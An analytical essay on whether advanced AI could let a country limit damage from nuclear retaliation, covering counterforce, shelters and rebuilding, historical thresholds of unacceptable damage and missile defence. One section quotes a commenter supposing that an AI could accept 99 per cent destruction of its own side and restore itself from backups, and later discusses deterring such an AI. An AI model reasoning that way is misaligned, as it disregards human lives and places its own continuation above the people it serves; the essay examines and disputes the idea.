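# AI, Damage Limitation and Recovery after Nuclear Retaliation

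## What damage limitation is and what AI might add

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking, or from other acts a country will not tolerate, by leading the rival to expect a nuclear response whose harm to it would outweigh any gain. It depends on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already been attacked. If enough of that country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker, launching one would be suicidal even if it went as planned.

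The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would still work after an attack, and nuclear states put considerable effort into protecting their weapons. The United States has a triad of missiles in hardened silos, missiles in submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can keep moving.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a November 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours that bargaining between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more about the dispute and will run a higher risk of escalation. They gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is by their estimate about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional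 forces are far superior, but the United States loses its leverage on the issues Russia cares about most.

Strategists also sort nuclear strikes by target into counterforce strikes, which aim at weapons and their command, and countervalue strikes, which aim at cities, people and industry. A counterforce attacker has to find nearly every weapon, including those at sea, and hit them all at nearly the same moment. A country retaliating against cities needs far fewer successful strikes, because a city cannot move or hide and one warhead can wreck its center. This is the main reason strategists have thought a few surviving weapons are enough. Winter-Levy noted that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine would probably have no meaningful victory. The doctrine of assured destruction builds on this by requiring a country to keep enough surviving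 weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in any circumstances. Unacceptable damage means a loss high enough to deter, and how high that is has never been clear.

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons can do to one's own country, by striking them first, intercepting them or preparing to survive them. Strategists have long disputed whether a country gains anything by trying. Advanced AI reopens the question because it might change how far a country could reduce that harm.

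### Three ways to stop retaliation

Most writing on AI and deterrence is about preventing a second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani listed three ways a state could do this. It could destroy its rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to launch. Or it could strengthen its missile defences until the rival's threat to retaliate was no longer credible.

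Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons requires finding them first, and those on submarines are the hardest to find. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. As Winter-Levy described the case for AI to 80,000 Hours, machine learning could combine faint signals from sonar, detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick out a wake on the surface. Swarms of underwater drones could add to the coverage. He doubted that this would work well enough, because the drones have limited endurance, some sensors would have to sit in waters that the rival controls, and the rival can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

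From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times fairly good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But before acting, a president would have to believe that the US had located every submarine and mobile missile launcher at the same time, which is much harder.

An attack on the command network might only delay retaliation, although the network looks like an easier target than the launchers because it has fewer parts. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch in the United States, so an assassination could leave a gap until a successor took over. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The paper adds that a government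 worried about this could give more people launch authority or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either step would make an accidental war more likely. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the networks are too redundant to silence for good, and that an attacker could realistically gain only minutes or hours of confusion in which to keep hunting for launchers.

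Interception faces different obstacles, according to the same essay. Outbuilding an attacker's missiles would be expensive, a rival could add warheads or sabotage the work during the years of construction, and weapons could be delivered by other means, from stealth bombers to smuggling. But a defence could be combined with a first strike. If the strike destroyed most of an arsenal, the interceptors would have far fewer missiles to stop, and the essay considers this combination more plausible than either approach alone.

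None of these writers claims to know how the contest would end. Goldstein and Salib think nuclear arsenals may be hard to overcome because they are so primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, the missiles can run on 1950s technology, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that isn't on a network. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise expects that rivals could harden their forces enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in AI. The essay's answer depends on the opponent. It gives the United States little chance of overcoming China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons give it to protect them better. Russia has no such industry and seems worse placed in the long run, though more because of economic decline than because of any disarming strike.

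If that is roughly right, an attacker has to plan on some weapons surviving, but its plan could still work. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a counterforce strike as destroying "almost all" of the silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so that what remains cannot deliver a "sufficiently deterring" blow. By that definition, the attacker's limit depends on how much damage it would suffer rather than how many weapons survive, and it can also reduce damage without attacking the weapons.

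### Absorbing the strike and rebuilding

Even if some warheads arrived, a country could still come out of the war with its power largely intact if each explosion destroyed less than it would today and the country recovered quickly from the losses. Advocates have made this case for absorbing and rebuilding mainly in online forums, in comments a few paragraphs long. Their arguments are informal and have no modelling behind them, but the reasoning is clear enough to test.

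Cities make good hostages because people live packed together in them and much of an economy's industrial knowledge is in the heads of specialists who took decades to train. If AI-controlled machines could do every industrial task, from mining ore to making microchips and more such machines, labour would no longer limit construction, and a country could dig shelters for its whole population. It could also scatter its factories and duplicate each step of the supply chain. This would be less efficient, but no single explosion would destroy anything irreplaceable. Industrial skills would be stored as computer files, with copies in many places. After an attack, radiation-tolerant robots would clear the rubble and install prefabricated plant made in the surviving factories. The same industrial base could also mass-produce interceptors for missile defence.

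A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes an extreme version of the argument, claiming that "an AI could be fine with 99% destruction of their own side" if the enemy's side were completely destroyed, because the remaining 1% could rebuild unopposed. The commenter reasons that AI infrastructure can be dispersed and that any AI lost in the attack can be restored from a backup after the war.

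The comment begins with a country that has become less sensitive to damage and ends with an AI that is indifferent to nearly all of it. The essayist replied that how large a lead someone needs before striking depends on what they value. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future and can be restored from copies might strike with a modest advantage. A state that values its living citizens is far easier to threaten and would want to win with almost no losses. The essayist did not think a democratic United States would try to overpower China unless it was practically certain of escaping a catastrophic response. The essayist added that once machines do the work, leaders no longer need their civilians for production or defence, and leaders who are safe themselves may become readier to gamble with everyone else's lives.

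The essayist has the stronger argument, at least for any government that answers to its people. A backup can restore a trained AI system but not the people killed. Any benefit from the absorb-and-rebuild idea would be greater for industry than for the population, so a government that puts casualties first will be least interested in the cheap part of the programme.

There are practical doubts too. Shelters keep people alive for a time, but survivors who come out to ruined farms and broken transport can starve a few months later. Growth that looks exponential on paper is slowed by delays, because a solar panel takes time to generate the energy used to make it, and a machine tool takes time to make up for the machine time used to build it. Building more warheads may also cost a rival less than building more of everything else costs the defender. And a country with an enormous lead in AI might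 get most of what it wanted through trade, money and political influence, without risking nuclear retaliation. None of these doubts is decisive, but the one about food is probably the hardest to answer, because surviving factories would not feed people through the first winter.

The argument also depends on an AI leader, which from here on means a country whose AI is far enough ahead to speed up its research, manufacturing and construction well beyond its rivals'. No such country exists. In late 2026, AI systems write software and assist with research, but no country has an industrial system that can reproduce itself from raw materials, or robots that can rebuild a bombed region without large numbers of people. The expectation that these might come quickly rests on claims like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought,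 that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That forecast is conditional on such AI being built. Even if it came true, a country ahead in designing machines would need time to get ahead in manufacturing and construction, and recent leads in AI have been short. Wildeford estimated that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and thought it could probably steal the leading models if it wanted to.

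### Adding up the loss

Shelters, interceptors and spare factories do such different things that comparing them takes a common account. A simple one is:

**total loss = (warheads arriving × damage per warhead) + wider effects + output lost until recovery**

Damage per warhead covers blast, heat, fire and local fallout. Wider effects reach far beyond the targets: electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion; nuclear winter, a cooling and darkening of the climate by soot from burning cities; and the hunger that either would cause. Output lost until recovery is the difference between what the economy would have produced without the attack and what it actually produces before it recovers.

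| Means of limiting damage | Term it reduces |
|---|---|
| Striking enemy weapons first; missile and air defence | Warheads arriving |
| Shelters and evacuation | Damage per warhead, in lives |
| Dispersed automated industry | Damage per warhead, in output; also the time to recover |
| Protected electronics | Wider effects from EMP; also the time to recover |
| Emergency food | Wider effects on climate and food supply |
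| Fast rebuilding | Output lost until recovery |

Adding deaths to lost steel production requires putting a price on a life, so a damage estimate has to count deaths and lost output separately. Fast rebuilding greatly reduces lost output but does little to reduce deaths, unless it restores water, medicine and food in time to save people.

The effects of the means inside the brackets multiply. For example, a defence that stopped nine in ten warheads, combined with shelters that halved the deaths from each of the rest, would cut direct deaths to a twentieth of what they would otherwise be. This calculation somewhat overstates the protection because it treats all warheads as equal. A retaliating country would aim several at each of the largest cities, so the few that got through would tend to do more than average harm. The same caution applies to the test case used as the common example, in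 which 200 surviving warheads are fired at a country of 340 million people.

Reductions in direct deaths and in deaths from wider effects add rather than multiply, so a defence that prevents most direct deaths can still leave the total high. Suppose that direct and wider effects would each have killed the same number. Cutting direct deaths to a twentieth while leaving the others unchanged reduces the total to about 53 per cent of what it was, which is no better than halving both. Interceptors reduce soot because fewer cities burn, but a single explosion above the atmosphere can produce a widespread EMP, and interceptors that engage warheads only as they descend on their targets can't prevent that. Goldstein and Salib describe an extreme case in which a weaker state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and harm its enemy through the effects on the climate. Missile defence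 would not help if those explosions burned enough material to cause a nuclear winter.

The last term depends on both the depth of the loss and its length. If an economy loses half its annual output and recovers in a straight line over twenty years, it forgoes the equivalent of five years of pre-war production, compared with one year if recovery takes four. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Automated construction matters to the argument because it could shorten recovery. But machines can start rebuilding only with the power, materials and spare parts that survive the attack, and an enemy who knows this can target those supplies.

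## Deciding how much damage would deter

A country can claim to have blunted a rival's retaliation only if it has some idea of how much loss its own leaders would refuse to risk. Officials and scholars have put that threshold anywhere from a single city to about 30 per cent of the population. They were often trying to settle another question, such as the size of a missile force, and this influenced their estimates.

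### The American criteria of the 1960s

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known answer and changed it several times. In late 1963 he wanted a force that could absorb an attack and still destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 per cent of the Soviet population (68 million people) and half of Soviet industry, according to the US budget director's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara told the president that "intolerable punishment" would mean 55 million deaths and the loss of more than two-thirds of industry. Those deaths would have been a little under a quarter of the 240 million people he expected the Soviet Union to have by 1970.

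Most later writers use the version in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. That version required the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book quotes their description of these figures as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president and Congress then accepted.

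These documents do not derive the number from evidence about what Soviet leaders would tolerate. McNamara admitted in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction it had to threaten. But the criterion was very useful in budget arguments. The armed services had proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. Gordon cited the 1963 criterion when he questioned the need for more than 950 Minuteman missiles. A planner who wants to limit missile purchases needs a stopping point, and a high one is easier to defend against generals who want more.

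### Why the damage curve flattens

Enthoven and Smith's book includes a table showing the deaths and industrial losses that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would cause if delivered on Soviet cities. The figures below are from an earlier version in McNamara's 1964 memorandum, using the copy at the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. They assume little protection from fallout. The last column is calculated from the others.

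| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

The curve flattens because the attacker hits the largest cities first. The fifty largest Soviet cities held 18 per cent of the population and 52 per cent of industrial capacity. The next 150 added only 12 per cent of the population and 21 per cent of industry, and each smaller town still required a warhead. Beyond about 850 warheads, the attacker would be hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara calculated that his missiles alone could kill 105 million people. He found that also sending the bombers, with about 600 more weapons,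 would add 10 to 15 million deaths and raise industrial destruction by a percentage point or two.

McNamara's planners settled on 400 delivered megatons, and the 1964 criterion is just below the damage the table lists for that amount. The threshold seems to have come at least partly from the shape of the curve. That is a sensible way to decide when to stop buying weapons, but it is little help in judging how much damage would deter an opponent.

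The estimates also changed over time. In the book, as the State Department reports, 100 warheads kill 37 million people (15 per cent) and destroy 59 per cent of industry, and 200 kill 21 per cent and destroy 72 per cent. The estimated death toll from the first 100 warheads had therefore risen by almost half since 1964. In 1965 the Department of Defense also stopped giving extra weight to arms factories. Because these factories were tightly clustered, the weighting had made small attacks look more destructive. The estimates for small attacks therefore seem to be the least settled part of the curve, and they matter most to a country hoping that only a few warheads will arrive.

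For that country, the same defence would also prevent a larger share of deaths in a small attack than in a large one. Stopping three-quarters of 1,600 warheads would leave 400 and cut deaths by 42 per cent, from 118 million to 68 million. Stopping three-quarters of 400 would leave 100 and cut deaths by 63 per cent. Both results assume that the warheads that get through hit the biggest cities, which an attacker could not fully ensure.

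Fallout shelters reduce deaths but not industrial destruction, the other half of the criterion. In the 1964 figures, a nationwide Soviet shelter programme cut deaths in a 400-warhead attack from 68 million to 51 million, but industrial destruction stayed at 74 per cent. A country could therefore bring deaths below the criterion's threshold and still lose most of its factories. With enough dispersal of industry, it could also keep industrial destruction below the threshold while deaths remained above theirs.

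The threshold is easier to reach against some countries than others. The ten largest cities in the United States held 25 per cent of the projected population, compared with 8 per cent in the Soviet Union. Part of that gap probably comes from counting whole metropolitan areas as American cities, since the largest had 12.4 million people. Still, a percentage loss that required hundreds of warheads against the Soviet Union would have required fewer against the United States.

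### Smaller thresholds

Other American officials thought less would be enough. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* collects their estimates. Admiral Arleigh Burke believed in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, though he wanted a much larger submarine fleet to make sure that enough survived. General Maxwell Taylor said in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter the Soviet Union.

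Britain could not afford even that many, so its planners asked what the Soviet leadership would least like to lose. They chose Moscow, the capital of a highly centralised state, and the requirement that the British force be able to destroy it became known as the Moscow criterion. When the Soviet Union put missile defences around the city, Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade meant to get its submarine-launched warheads past them. In 1978 the diplomat Antony Duff and the scientist Ronald Mason led a study of what a replacement force would need to do. Its options included destroying the command centres in and around Moscow, inflicting "breakdown" damage, enough to stop a city functioning, on about ten other cities, and inflicting lesser but still grave damage on about thirty targets. The options that left Moscow out avoided the need to get past its defences.

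French strategists under Charles de Gaulle argued that a weaker country need only threaten more damage than its conquest would be worth, and that France was a smaller prize than the United States. That reasoning supports a modest force when the dispute is about France's survival. It is less helpful when the stakes are high for the attacker, as they might be if a country thought winning would give it lasting control over everyone else. More recent French presidents have spoken of striking an enemy's centres of power rather than its cities.

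McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set the lowest threshold. In "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he accused analysts of living in an unreal world when they treated the loss of dozens of cities as something a leader might choose. He wrote that real leaders would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history".

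Bundy's claim gets some support from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he worked in the White House. McNamara later wrote that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, but that this advantage did not tempt Kennedy's government to consider attacking. Yet Kennedy went ahead with the blockade of Cuba even though, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, he put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Leaders may therefore accept a considerable risk of losing a city even if they would never knowingly sacrifice one.

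Bundy's threshold is most convincing when the leader has a peaceful alternative. If he believes a nuclear attack is coming whatever he does, he is choosing between losing some cities and losing more, and a first strike that limits the damage might seem the better option. So the threshold depends partly on what the leader expects to happen if he does nothing.

Those who plan a deterrent tend to want it to do more damage than Bundy thought necessary. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, considers the problem from the Soviet side. It describes a possible Soviet missile force that, on a very cautious Soviet planner's assumptions, would kill less than 10 per cent of Americans after an American first strike, and allows that Moscow might find this unsatisfactory. Ten per cent of Americans was then about 20 million people.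 A government can think its deterrent inadequate while its opponent is thoroughly deterred, because its planners worry that the weapons will work badly and the opponent's leaders have to worry that they will work well.

### Losses that states have survived

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945, roughly one in seven of its people, and Soviet authorities put the material damage at about 30 per cent of national wealth. That share of deaths corresponds to about 100 one-megaton warheads in Enthoven and Smith's table. The Soviet state survived and came out of the war as one of two superpowers.

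Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, argued in a 1977 *Commentary* article that a country that had lost tens of millions of people to wars, famine and purges must define unacceptable damage differently from the United States. If he was right, even McNamara's criterion might have been too low to deter the Soviet Union.

This argument is weak because the Soviet leadership did not choose those losses. Germany invaded, and the leadership could expect surrender to be worse. Stalin tried hard to avoid provoking Hitler in the months before the invasion, which suggests he did not consider the losses of a war tolerable. The losses also came over four years, which gave the government time to move more than a thousand factories eastward and receive supplies from its allies, whereas a nuclear attack could do much of its damage in an afternoon.

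The war does show that a government can keep functioning after losses far above Bundy's threshold. Better shelters and faster rebuilding raise the amount of damage a country could survive, but nothing in the Soviet experience indicates that the amount it would choose to risk rises at the same rate.

### Unacceptable to whom

All these thresholds assume that the decision-maker minds losing people and cities. A leadership or an AI that cares mainly about its position decades later would count present losses only to the extent that they delay or weaken that position, and the delay depends on how fast the surviving economy can grow. An economy reduced to 10 per cent of its former size has to double about 3.3 times to recover, and one reduced to 1 per cent has to double about 6.6 times. Recovering from a 99 per cent loss would take more than 150 years at 3 per cent annual growth, but less than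 seven years if an automated economy could double every year.

These figures are illustrative and leave out everything that might stop the remaining 1 per cent from growing. But they suggest that the retaliating side could deter such an agent only by threatening its survival or its chance of being ahead after the war, for example by choosing targets that slow its recovery.

Automation could push an ordinary government some way in the same direction, because its leaders would no longer need civilians to produce and fight. The effect would presumably be stronger for authoritarian governments, which answer to fewer people than democratic ones do. It is more likely to lead to harder bargaining than to deliberate nuclear war. A ruler with less to lose might press a dispute over territory or resources further than before, and the other side might misjudge when to stop.

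The reply is that leaders have never valued their people only as workers and soldiers. They have families and friends in the cities, they want to be remembered well, and they have usually spent their lives trying to govern the country that would be ruined. They also want to stay in office, and they might not after a catastrophe they helped to cause. Andrian Danilevich, a general on the Soviet General Staff, described to American interviewers a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, Danilevich recalled, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked several times whether it was really only an exercise. This is one man's memory, told years later, but it suggests that Brezhnev was not indifferent to such losses, even though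 Pipes thought his country was hardened to them.

A retaliating country can also aim at whatever the attacker's decision-makers care about. The Moscow criterion was one example, and in 1980 President Carter approved a policy that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control. Deep bunkers would weaken this kind of threat.

On balance, the reply seems right about human leaders. Automation would remove one of their reasons for caution but leave the stronger ones, so the damage needed to deter them might rise, though probably not to anything like 99 per cent. The reply is much weaker for an AI, which has no family at risk, and the history of deterrence offers no evidence of how much damage such a system would find unacceptable.

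### A test case

The approximate military stockpiles below, for early 2025, allow these thresholds to be compared with existing arsenals. They come from the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes the most widely used public estimates, and exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
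| Britain | 225 |
| India | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 |

China had been adding about 100 warheads a year, so its total has probably grown since.

In the test case, 200 warheads survive and their owner fires all of them at a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States. Ballistic missiles carry 160 of the warheads and cruise missiles carry 40. Each warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons. Russia would have 200 warheads left if an attack destroyed about 95 per cent of its stockpile, and China would if it lost about two-thirds of its 2025 stockpile. Britain and France would each have 200 left only if most of their warheads survived.

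Two hundred warheads of 100 kilotons have a total yield of 20 megatons, but smaller weapons destroy more area per megaton than larger ones. Analysts account for this with "equivalent megatons", which they calculate by raising each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. Each of these warheads is about 0.22 equivalent megatons, and all 200 are about 43. That is less than half of the smallest attack in McNamara's table.

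A common rule of thumb for estimating deaths is to count the people inside the area where blast pressure exceeds five pounds per square inch, enough to wreck most houses. For a 100-kiloton warhead exploding at the height that maximises this area, it is about 32 square kilometres. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, a plausible average for the denser parts of American cities, each warhead would kill about 100,000 people. If all 200 arrived, direct deaths would be about 20 million, or 6 per cent of the American population. This is a round planning figure for comparing defences, not a forecast, and it excludes famine and other wider effects.

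| Threshold | Deaths it implies for 340 million people | Test-case warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb on one city (Bundy) | 100,000 | 1 |
| Ten bombs on ten cities (Bundy) | 1 million | 10 |
| Soviet share of deaths, 1941–45 | 49 million | about 490 |
| 20–25 per cent (Enthoven and Smith) | 68–85 million | about 680–850 |

The test case falls well short of the 1960s criterion on direct deaths alone, even if the target has no defence. But a president is unlikely to disregard 20 million deaths, so the criterion is a poor test of whether a leader would be deterred, whatever its merits for sizing a missile force.

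A defence must perform far better to keep damage below Bundy's threshold. If each warhead has the same independent chance of getting through, a country that wants to be 95 per cent sure of stopping all 200 must keep that chance to about one in 3,900 or less. If it could live with ten arriving on average, the chance could be as high as one in twenty. This gap is so wide that the choice of threshold may matter more than the quality of the interceptors.

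In a limited variant of the test case, the retaliating country fires only ten of its warheads, eight on ballistic missiles and two on cruise missiles. On the same average, they would kill about a million people, close to the number of Americans who have died in all their country's wars. The toll could be several times higher if all ten hit the most crowded districts of New York, and far lower if they hit remote bases. To be 95 per cent sure of stopping all ten, a defence could let through no more than about one warhead in 200. That is still a severe demand, but roughly twenty times less strict than the one for stopping all 200 warheads. The retaliating country would keep the other 190 in reserve, so a country hit by the first ten would still face almost all of the original threat.

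## Stopping ballistic missile warheads

Ballistic missiles carry 160 of the 200 warheads in the test case, so a defence that lets most of them through cannot limit the damage much, even if it stops the other 40. A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and releases its warheads in space, which then fall unpowered towards their targets. A defender can try to hit the missile while the engines burn (the boost phase), the warheads while they coast through space (midcourse), or the warheads as they come back through the atmosphere (the terminal phase).

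### Three chances to intercept

The boost phase of current intercontinental missiles lasts three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of scientists and engineers. The exhaust is bright, and one hit can keep every warhead on board from reaching its target, although a live warhead might still fall on another country along the way. But an interceptor has little time to reach the missile. Detecting the missile and roughly estimating its course takes about 65 seconds from launch if it is liquid-fuelled and 45 if it is solid-fuelled, but solid fuel also burns faster. To protect Boston from North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch, which leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. For launches from the north of the country, the panel found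 no safe place on land, at sea or in the air from which even a fast interceptor could reach the missile in time. Missiles deep inside Russia or China, or on a submarine in an unknown patch of ocean, would be even harder to reach, so most proposals now put boost-phase interceptors in orbit.

Midcourse flight lasts 20 to 30 minutes, which may be long enough for several attempts at interception, and a few interceptor bases can cover a continent. But with no air to slow light objects down, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can make balloons that look like warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. The interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the target, can detect objects only as points of light until the last few seconds. A defence that can't tell the objects apart has to shoot at all of them and may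 run out of interceptors. The attacker can also explode a warhead in space to blind the defence. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across that the long-range radars used to track warheads could not see through.

In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. The whole phase lasts less than a minute, so interceptors must be based close to what they protect. A battery might defend one metropolitan area. An attacker could target an undefended city instead, or send more warheads at the defended one than its battery has interceptors.

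### Why orbiting interceptors have to number in the thousands

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half, so nearly all of a constellation is away from any given missile base when a missile is launched there. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate how large a constellation has to be, using a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time between its release and the end of the missile's burn.

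An interceptor that leaves its satellite 30 seconds after a missile's launch and flies at four kilometres a second can travel 280 kilometres before the end of a 100-second burn. It therefore covers about 250,000 square kilometres. A constellation guarding against North Korea has to cover the Earth between about 43 degrees north and 43 degrees south, which is about 350 million square kilometres, so only about one interceptor in 1,400 is within reach of the launch at any moment. Four missiles fired together from one base would require about 5,600 interceptors, in line with the study's figure of more than 5,000. This allows one shot at each missile, and two shots would require twice as many interceptors.

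The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so a few seconds matter a great deal. If an attacker replaced missiles that burn for 190 seconds with ones that burn for 100, the same defender would need about five times as many interceptors. AI could help by recognising a launch sooner. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against the 190-second missile by about 30 per cent. The attacker would gain much more from the faster-burning missile, but would probably have to give up some payload. A 15-second release also leaves nobody time to decide whether to fire, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire on a peaceful space launch.

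The American Physical Society's panel did a more detailed calculation for two North Korean missiles, assuming that the defence fires almost automatically:

| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors to meet one missile | To meet ten launched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 289 seconds | at least 400 | about 4,000 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | about 170 seconds | at least 1,600 | about 16,000 |

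If 20 submarine missiles carried the test case's 160 warheads, eight on each, and burned like the Hwasong-18, a defender would need about 32,000 interceptors in orbit to get one shot at each missile. This assumes that the submarine fires them all from one place in quick succession. Missiles launched from widely separated places would meet different parts of the constellation, so the defender would need fewer interceptors. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has a little over 10,000 satellites.

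### The American record

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, each costing about $70 million. Interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. With only 20 tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, even if the tests were a fair sample of wartime conditions.

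The tests were unrepresentative of a real attack. The American Physical Society reports that only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and that the military timed every successful test so that sunlight lit the target against a dark background. When a test included decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. No test has involved several attacking missiles at once. The military plans to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, which would use up the whole force on about ten objects, including decoys.

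The panel judged the system's capability low and likely to stay low for 15 years. It considered only North Korea, and expected Russian and Chinese missiles to be much harder to stop. *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has demonstrated a capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. This is close to what the physicists concede, but a country facing 160 warheads would need far more.

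Defences have done better against shorter-range missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences appear to have stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Iran had given advance warning, and its missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead. The defence was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases. But at the same rates, 32 to 64 nuclear warheads would get through in the test case, enough to kill three to six million people at the earlier average of 100,000 deaths each.

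### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. His executive order asked for a design including, "at minimum", large numbers of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said that command and control will be its "secret sauce". In September 2026, Stein and colleagues complained that he was still resisting giving details of the system's components. Outside analysts therefore have to estimate its cost without knowing its size.

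Estimates for the orbiting layer range from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and the interceptor, with an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the most optimistic assumptions in these estimates require several thousand interceptors against the densest Chinese silo field, which has 110 silos. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so the government would in effect buy the constellation again every five years.

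These totals assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which the study calls the extreme low end. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs about $30 million, and the kill vehicle alone for one version of the ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed a much smaller network of 2,000 interceptors for about $25 billion, or roughly $12 million each including development. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending perhaps $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a national system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

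### How many get through

Leakage is the share of incoming warheads that get through a defence. The table shows results for the test case, assuming as before that each warhead has the same independent chance of getting through. The last two columns are for the eight ballistic warheads in the limited variant. The figures are illustrative and leave out the cruise missiles.

| Interception rate | Average arriving, of 160 | Chance that none arrives | Average arriving, of 8 | Chance that none arrives |
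|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | about 1 in 20 million | 0.8 | 43% |
| 99% | 1.6 | 20% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.16 | 85% | 0.008 | 99% |

A 90 per cent defence would prevent more than 14 million of the 16 million direct deaths these warheads would otherwise cause, but about 1.6 million people would still die, more than in Bundy's "disaster beyond history". Even a 99 per cent defence would leave a four-in-five chance of losing at least one city. Against eight warheads, though, it would probably stop them all.

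Supporters of layered defence argue that individual interceptors need not be 99.9 per cent reliable, because a defender can take several shots at each warhead. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents the separate layers as extra opportunities to shoot a missile down. If shots succeed or fail independently, three layers that each stop 90 per cent of the warheads reaching them will together stop 99.9 per cent. Under the same assumption, interceptors that hit 55 per cent of the time would need nine shots at each warhead to reach that rate.

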